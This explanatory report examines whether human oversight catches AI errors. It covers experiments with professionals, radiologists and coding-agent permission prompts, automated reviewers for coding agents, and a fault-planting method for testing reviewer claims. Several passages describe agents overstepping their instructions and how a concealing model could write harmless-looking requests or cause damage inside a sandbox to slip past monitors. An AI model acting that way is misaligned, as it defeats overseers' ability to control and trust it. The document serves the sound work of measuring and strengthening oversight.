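Some critics think requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies make flawed or controversial systems look acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the human overseer. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it.

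Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the second problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

How far oversight rules legitimise bad systems depends on what would happen without them. A rule that lets an agency keep a faulty benefits algorithm by adding a reviewer makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the algorithm. If the agency would have used it anyway, even a mediocre reviewer is probably an improvement. Ben Green's objection is strongest when the system would otherwise have been abandoned, which may well be the case when politicians face a controversial system. The EU's draft guidelines partly address this objection, since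 a high-risk system with a reviewer would still have to meet the Act's other requirements.

The argument about blame has more support from the accidents. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver and not the company, and Tesla has repeatedly pointed to its instructions to drivers. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the AI Act places the main duty on the provider, but after a failure, a provider could point out that the overseer had a stop button.

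Langer and colleagues include an argument that would limit this defence. It holds that an overseer is effective only with enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts and suitable intentions for the role. Its proponents argue that meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible and having those intentions. If they are right, a company can't withhold information that reviewers need and then hold them morally responsible for what they missed. Uber's driver has a weaker excuse under this test, having had a clear view of the road and working controls. Courts may apply a different standard.

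### Appeal and correction

Catching errors before they cause harm is only one reason to involve people. Lauber-Rönsberg lists accountability and human autonomy among the others. Her examples include a person re-examining a decision after someone contests it. Article 14 deals mainly with oversight while the system is in use, so it covers only some of these kinds of human involvement.

In an appeal, the affected person points to the decision, may have new information, and has a strong reason to pursue the matter, so the process does not depend on a reviewer noticing a rare fault in a long series of good results. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. A named official who has to give reasons can also be useful, even if they miss some errors.

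Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 applications and wrongly grants another 200. If half of the people who were wrongly refused appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, appeals fix 80 of the 400 errors, or one in five. This would be a poor way to prevent errors, but it matters a great deal to those 80 people, and a cluster of successful appeals could reveal a fault in the system. People whose applications were wrongly granted are unlikely to complain, so appeals will mostly reveal wrongful refusals.

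This reply to Ben Green is convincing where someone can discover and reverse a bad decision. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit after an appeal, though perhaps too late to prevent an eviction. An appeal cannot help a person killed by a car or an aircraft. A risk assessment that relies on human review to prevent such harm still needs to estimate how often the reviewer will miss it.

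## Measurements of people checking AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how often people catch an AI system's mistakes. Some of the experiments also show how often people reject correct output, which matters just as much when the system is usually right.

### Overseers of fair and unfair advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to make 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done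 well.

About a third of the participants chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on its recommendations might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

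These people ignored much of the AIs' advice, good and bad alike, rather than rubber-stamping it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. People checking a system need to disagree with it when it is wrong, so frequent disagreement alone doesn't show that they are checking it well.

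The sample was large and came from the right professions, but participants earned only about €5 each, and nobody had trained them to spot discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them asked for better guidance on when to override an AI, and said they could not judge their decisions without learning the outcomes. The centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. That seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

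### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Two meta-analyses compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The results are in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.5 is considered a medium effect.

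| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2026 figures need some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap gave results in the same direction.

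In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, little better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

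The arithmetic shows how demanding this is. For a yes-or-no question, let $a$ be the share of answers the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

and the reviewer improves on the AI only if $(1-a)c$ is larger than $af$. If the people checking hotel reviews corrected a third of the AI's errors, for example, they must also have spoiled about 18% of its correct answers. An AI that is right 99% of the time leaves even less room. A reviewer who corrects half of its errors still lowers the overall accuracy by wrongly overturning more than about one correct answer in 200.

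Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though, and a safety argument should weight mistakes by the harm they cause. If a missed error does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the same reviewer would reduce total harm even while rejecting half of the correct answers. So a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if they catch a good share of the dangerous errors and the organisation can tolerate the delays.

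Most of these experiments also tested beginners. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), the typical study in the first meta-analysis had a single session, no practice and a median of 30 trials. Only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which people learned whether they had been right. A trained reviewer who gets regular feedback might do better, but many workplaces don't provide it either.

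### Aids that might help

Explaining the AI's reasoning is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI advice that came with explanations, but the studies with and without explanations also differed in other ways. A separate meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

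Dividing the work between the person and the AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is also only an association, and in 2024 the researchers had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. A plausible explanation for the better results is that a person who does the part they are better at doesn't have to notice the AI failing at it. The main benefit for a safety argument may be that it no longer depends on the person catching the AI's errors in that part of the work.

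### Doctors and recruiters

People's average accuracy when checking an AI can be much higher than their accuracy when the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. An analyst who used 80% as the chance of a radiologist catching the AI's mistake would greatly overestimate that chance.

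*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. This looks much like the automation complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues measured.

Research on doctors who use language models is at an early stage. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with AI did not always outperform the AI alone in studies that tested both. The quality of medical documentation improved, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. A reader could easily mistake better-written notes for more accurate ones.

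### One dangerous command

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before a risky step, so the user acts as a safety check dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action.

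The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would therefore slightly underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both.

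Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The drop is still consistent with the vigilance experiments.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and was about to replace the human check. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so engineers working on their own systems may do better than 13.6%. The 89% figure probably overstates how well the classifier performs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even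 allowing for all this, the classifier did far better than the testers, but the study doesn't measure how well a careful engineer would do when reviewing one important change.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic infers from this that many people click without reading, which may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

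Let $d$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $m$ the share of dangerous requests that the user approves, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is

$$(1-d)(1-f) + dm$$

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently, users who catch every dangerous request approve 96.9% of all requests, and users who catch none approve 97.0%. That difference is too small to distinguish the two groups by their approval rates.

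*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and approved 713, or 99%. Boredom can't explain this high approval rate, as it might with a human reviewer. Most likely, nearly all the requests were fine.

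Anthropic's better evidence from its logs is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The same people evidently object more often when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

### How users change with experience

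Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people mostly interrupted to help get the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions are encouraging because they show that people are paying some attention, but they don't show that people would stop a harmful command, especially one that takes a second to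 run.

A survey suggests that developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not necessarily check its actions with the same care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss actions such as deleting a file or reading a password, which may leave no trace in the finished code. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits, so they may have overstated how careful they are.

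### What the developers changed

Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without approval, and such a command can do almost anything.

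Both companies responded by handing most of the decisions to another AI model. OpenAI released its automated reviewer in April 2026, and Codex sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In August, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

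In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Checking three suspicious requests is much easier than checking 720 mostly harmless ones, but the user doesn't see the requests that the reviewer wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, the reviewer approved about 10% of the actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

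Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the change only weakly, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in a test missed 86% of dangerous commands. Sitting down to check one important change is very different from answering a long series of requests over an afternoon.

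### Old problems in a new setting

At the seminar that Langer and colleagues recorded, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the supposedly new problems in overseeing AI are "not so new at all". The measurements mostly support this. Warnings, for example, have little effect. Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be attentive, and the recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one after reading a warning about it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

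Permission requests have the same flaw as the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, because they usually show a command and not its effect on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file mishaps involving agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not give enough information; some reports involved both. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. Showing which files would be changed or deleted might help, but closer attention to the request would not.

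Unlike a pilot in a dive, a person whose coding agent asks permission can take time to answer, so the pressure comes from the delay. At 30 seconds per request, a person would need six hours to check the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot and find the seven that the automated reviewer refused. If users turn the requests off, they have to catch the agent while it works or find the damage afterwards. Anthropic's longest uninterrupted turns had reached about 45 minutes by January 2026. Discovery can take far longer when nobody is looking. Missing biological filters went unnoticed at Anthropic for 11 months.

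Discovering an agent's mistake late is often good enough, because people can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its business customers were irreversible, such as sending an email. At that rate, an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000, and a person's limited attention is best used on those.

Less expert reviewers are a harder problem because extra time helps them less. Airline pilots know what normal flight looks like, so another minute might have let the Lion Air crew work out what was wrong. It would be less useful to people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, like those judging hotel reviews. Wu and colleagues cite research in which developers struggled to review an agent's unfamiliar code and sometimes relied on its passing tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests could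 easily share the same mistake.

The older accidents are no guide to a system that hides what it is doing. A stuck valve misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but it did not adapt to what they were checking. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model concealing its intentions could write a permission request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. They were writing about an automated reviewer, but a person who saw only the same request would have no better chance of noticing.

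## How to test a claim that people will catch an AI system's failures

Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a company's website software, and an engineer must approve each change before it goes live. The company claims in its safety case that the engineers will stop at least 99% of dangerous changes. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands, but reviewing code is a different task, so the claim could still be true. The company can find out by planting known faults among the agent's real changes and counting how many the engineers approve. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way since about 2000, and one hospital has tried it on radiologists.

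### Deciding what counts as a miss

Two people looking at the same change should agree on whether it is dangerous. The company might list four kinds of dangerous change: those that delete customer data, expose it to outsiders, switch off a security check or give the agent new permissions. The deadline for spotting a fault is the moment the change goes live. If an engineer spots it the next morning, the deadline has passed, but the company should still record the delay because the delay affects how much harm the fault could do.

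An engineer might also reject a dangerous change for an unrelated reason, such as untidy code. The agent could then tidy the code and submit the same fault again. The company should therefore ask engineers why they rejected a change, and count a fault as caught only if they identify it.

The company also has to count the safe changes that engineers reject, because an engineer who rejected every change would stop all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

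### Keeping the work normal

The participants should be the engineers who will do the job, including new hires and night staff, for the same reason that GAMA prefers airline pilots to test pilots. Nobody who helped devise the faults should take part.

The people being tested should work full shifts with their usual queue of changes, messages and automated warnings, because a short test with a light workload could miss a decline in their performance. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on.

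If the company's review tool normally labels the agent's code as AI-generated, the test should keep the label, because labels can affect how people review code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code but did not scan it more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found, so the extra time may not have helped.

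Engineers should know that the company plants faults, and agree to it, but not know when a fault is coming. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment in which developers first did an ordinary code review. The researchers then told them the study was about security and let those who had missed the vulnerability look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed this well-known and easily detected flaw, but a significant share of those who missed it found it once they knew it was there. An announced test would therefore measure how well engineers do on a second look, which they don't normally get.

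### Making and removing the faults

An AI model can produce realistic faults in bulk. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues did this for a programming course with 917 students (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026). When AI-written code passed hidden tests, their system prompted the model for five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed a test.

The company would need to change the last step to keep only faulty versions that pass its usual tests but fail a check hidden from both the engineers and the agent. Its automated tests already stop some bad changes, so the engineers matter most for the ones that pass those tests.

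The students were more likely to fix a planted fault on the next attempt than a failure that arose naturally. Many of the natural failures came from badly worded requests, and the students could see failed tests in both cases, so the difference is weak evidence of how well people notice faults. But it suggests that small faults in otherwise correct code may be easier to fix than the mistakes a model makes by itself. So the company should also test people with real mistakes from the agent's past work.

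No planted fault may go live. Once the engineer has decided, the review tool should reveal the fault, discard the faulty version and queue the clean one for a fresh review. Hopkins wants every approval tied to a specific version, which is especially important when the company has deliberately made a dangerous copy. Similarly, an airport screener who spots a false threat has to examine the bag again without it.

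### How many faults the test needs

If engineers miss a share $m$ of dangerous changes, the chance that they catch all of $n$ planted faults is $(1-m)^n$. To support a miss rate of 1% or less with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a team with a miss rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

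The company therefore needs to plant 299 faults, and its reviewers must catch all of them. If it plants one fault in every 200 reviews, it will need about 60,000 reviews. Fifty engineers who each review ten changes a day would take about six months to do that many.

| Claimed catch rate | Planted faults, all caught | Reviews | Working days for 50 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 2 |
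| 90% | 29 | 5,800 | 12 |
| 95% | 59 | 11,800 | 24 |
| 99% | 299 | 59,800 | 120 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 599,000 | 1,198 |

Requiring a perfect score fails many good teams. A team that misses one dangerous change in 200, half the rate the claim allows, would pass the 299-fault test only 22% of the time. The company could instead plant 773 faults and allow up to three misses, which gives the same confidence and raises that team's chance of passing to 46%. It has to choose the rule in advance, because extending the test after a miss makes it easier for a team that doesn't meet the claim to pass. Suppose the company starts with 299 faults, sees one miss and extends the test to 473, the number needed for a test designed to allow one miss. A team with a miss rate of exactly 1% would then have nearly an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

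Suppose engineers miss five of the first 100 faults. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 10%, because a team that misses 10% of faults would still miss five or fewer out of 100 about one time in 17.

A false claim can often be exposed much sooner. If engineers catch 99% of dangerous changes, the chance that they miss two or more of the first ten faults is about 0.4%. Testing ten faults takes only 2,000 reviews, or four days, so the company should run a small pilot before committing to six months.

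### Why 299 copies of one fault are not enough

The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Kwon (2026) shows how much this can matter in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. In tests of AI code reviewers, one set-up found 22 of 24 planted defects and another found 14. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. But the 24 results came from three runs on the same eight cases. After Kwon allowed for that, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold.

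In the same way, if the company copied one fault into 299 changes, it would mostly learn about that fault. Results from the same engineer are also related, since a careless one may miss several. A rough correction for the number of independent results is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where $k$ is the number of faults each engineer sees and $r$ is the correlation between results from the same engineer. With 50 engineers, each sees about six faults. If $r$ is 0.1, the 299 results are worth only about 200 independent ones. With the same 50 engineers, the company would need about 670 faults to support its claim, because $k$ rises as each engineer sees more of them.

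### False threats in airport X-rays

In 2000 the FAA was introducing threat image projection at US airports. The system randomly showed screeners fictional images of guns and other threats during their shifts and recorded their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Many airports worldwide now use such systems, and screeners in the European Union who score too low must have more training.

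*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to insert a false threat into 2.9% of baggage images. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, screeners caught 79% of the items, a lower detection rate than for the false threats.

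A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images still had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted faults can therefore distinguish better reviewers from worse ones, even if scores on them overstate how good everyone is.

Some false images are easy to spot because they look artificial, such as a projected bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images from one airport. They estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if none of its false threats were badly aligned. That is a small error for an airport, but an extra 1.1 percentage points would more than double a miss rate of 1%. The company could check for this problem by having outside security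 specialists build elaborate faults by hand, much as airports use covert tests.

The detection rate for false images also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport said only that it replaced at least 10% of them a year. Using each fault only once would avoid this doubt.

Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 false images before the score was minimally reliable for comparing individuals. An engineer who reviews ten changes a day, with one fault in 200, would take about eight years to see 100 faults. The company can measure the team's performance but has no sound basis for ranking or punishing individual engineers.

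### Reader studies in medicine

In a reader study, doctors interpret scans for which the researchers already know the correct answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans, recommends readers who resemble the intended users and confidence intervals that allow for differences between readers and between cases. If a manufacturer reuses test cases, the guidance calls for new readers and a low limit on how often each case appears. It warns that doctors may read differently when they know that no patient's care depends on the answer, or when they realise that an unusual number of scans show disease.

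*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often radiologists missed cancers in their ordinary work and in a laboratory test. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 scans with known cancers and 50 normal scans to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part. None reported recognising a planted scan, and the researchers kept the results out of official records. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

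The two settings differed in several ways, so the study can't prove that the rarity of cancer caused the gap. The 30% miss rate is also based on only 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. But someone who had run only the laboratory test would have badly underestimated the miss rate in ordinary work.

Radiologists had originally passed some of the planted scans as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The company could likewise reuse changes that its engineers once approved and later had to undo. Otherwise it may test the engineers only on faults that are easy to see.

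Many reader studies measure whether software helps doctors, but a safety case needs evidence on whether people catch the software's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study that comes closer to providing this. It included scans on which an AI had marked bulging arteries that were not there, and the nine readers did not know that these false marks were included. The researchers first showed them five correct AI findings to build trust. The company could get a similar effect by letting engineers work with the agent for some weeks before planting any errors.

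Tests with people are still uncommon even in this field. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the summaries for 717 authorised devices and found that only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop. The summaries may omit some tests, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

### Whether planting faults changes the reviewers

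Planted faults can make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which students searched for two rare letters. The researchers planted extra examples, mostly of one letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

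Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing code, so the effect may differ in size for code review. But if the company plants faults only during the test, the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the miss rate afterwards. If it keeps planting them after the test, the improvement becomes part of the safeguard. It should then vary the faults widely, because engineers may improve mainly at finding the kinds it plants.

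How often the company plants faults also matters. If one real change in 10,000 is dangerous, planting a fault in one of every 200 changes makes dangerous changes about 50 times as common. For part of the test, the company could plant a fault in only one of every 400 changes and see whether the miss rate rises.

A lower rate also means a longer test, but engineers would do nearly all of the 60,000 reviews anyway. The extra work is mainly the 299 planted faults, which would take about 670 hours at 15 minutes per review and two hours to devise each fault. If this is too much work for a start-up, it can test a claim of 90% with 29 faults and take less credit for its reviewers.

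### Faults that nobody thought to plant

A capable agent might make mistakes too subtle for the testers to imagine, or hide a harmful change on purpose. Let $h$ be the share of dangerous changes that are unlike anything in the test. Then the overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-h)\,m_{\text{tested}} + h\,m_{\text{untested}}$$

If $h$ is 2% and engineers miss all of those changes, they miss at least 2% of all dangerous changes, even if they catch every planted fault. The 99% claim therefore also assumes that at most one dangerous change in 100 is invisible to a reviewer, and planting more of the same faults can't show that.

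The company can reduce the gap by asking its most capable model to write faults that an engineer will miss. A good result would then cover the faults this model can devise, though a later model might write ones that are harder to catch. The objection seems right about deliberate concealment, so the safety case should give reviewers little or no credit for stopping it. The test is still worth running, because engineers who miss ordinary faults are unlikely to catch cleverly hidden ones.

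### After the agent or the workflow changes

A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and a more reliable one may make engineers less watchful. Changing the review screen, the workload or the staff can also affect the miss rate. After any of these changes, the company should treat the old result as provisional and test again.

If the company replaces its agent every three months, it will have time to plant only about 150 faults per version. Even if engineers catch them all, the upper limit on the miss rate will be about 2%, which is too high to support the 99% claim. The company could combine results from several versions, but only if it has evidence that their faults are equally easy to see. Otherwise it should claim 98%.

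### Putting the result into the safety case

Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 changes a year and one in 10,000, or ten a year, is dangerous. Under the original claim, engineers would let through at most one dangerous change every ten years. If the test ends with five misses in 100, a cautious analyst would use the upper limit of 10% for the miss rate and expect engineers to let through up to one a year.

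The company also needs an argument that connects the number to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published safety argument for AI because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The company would have to argue that the planted faults resemble the agent's real ones, that the engineers worked under normal conditions, that nothing important has changed since, and that some other safeguard covers the faults the test left out. Any of these could be wrong even if the count is right. For each one, the company should give its evidence in the safety case and state what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a real incident of a kind the test left out.

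### What to do if the claim fails

With an upper limit of 10%, the company has several ways to get back to one dangerous change every ten years:

| Response | What it would take | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the credit for reviewers | An agent that makes dangerous changes a tenth as often | The company has to prove that the agent has improved |
| Slow the system | 10,000 changes a year instead of 100,000 | It loses most of the agent's work |
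| Add an independent barrier | An automated check that stops 90% of the dangerous changes engineers miss | The check may overlook the same faults as the engineers |
| Limit the harm | Controls that make nine out of ten missed changes harmless | The agent can no longer do some useful tasks |

The company can also try to improve the reviews. Slowing the system may help, because engineers would have fewer changes to check. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time for a similar reason, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how detection changes over time. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment that compared how reviewers checked code when given no special instructions, a request to look for security problems, or a security checklist. The company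 could randomly assign its engineers to such conditions and compare the share of planted faults each group misses.

An automated check needs its own test on the faults that engineers missed. Five missed faults are too few for that, so the company would have to collect more.

The company can limit the harm even if nobody notices the fault before the change goes live. If it keeps deleted data for 30 days, for example, an engineer who discovers a deletion the next morning can still restore the data. Staff then have 30 days to find such a deletion instead of having to catch it before approval, and the company can test whether they do. The extra time would not help with exposed customer data, because outsiders may already have copied it. To prevent that, the company would have to deny the agent access to the data.
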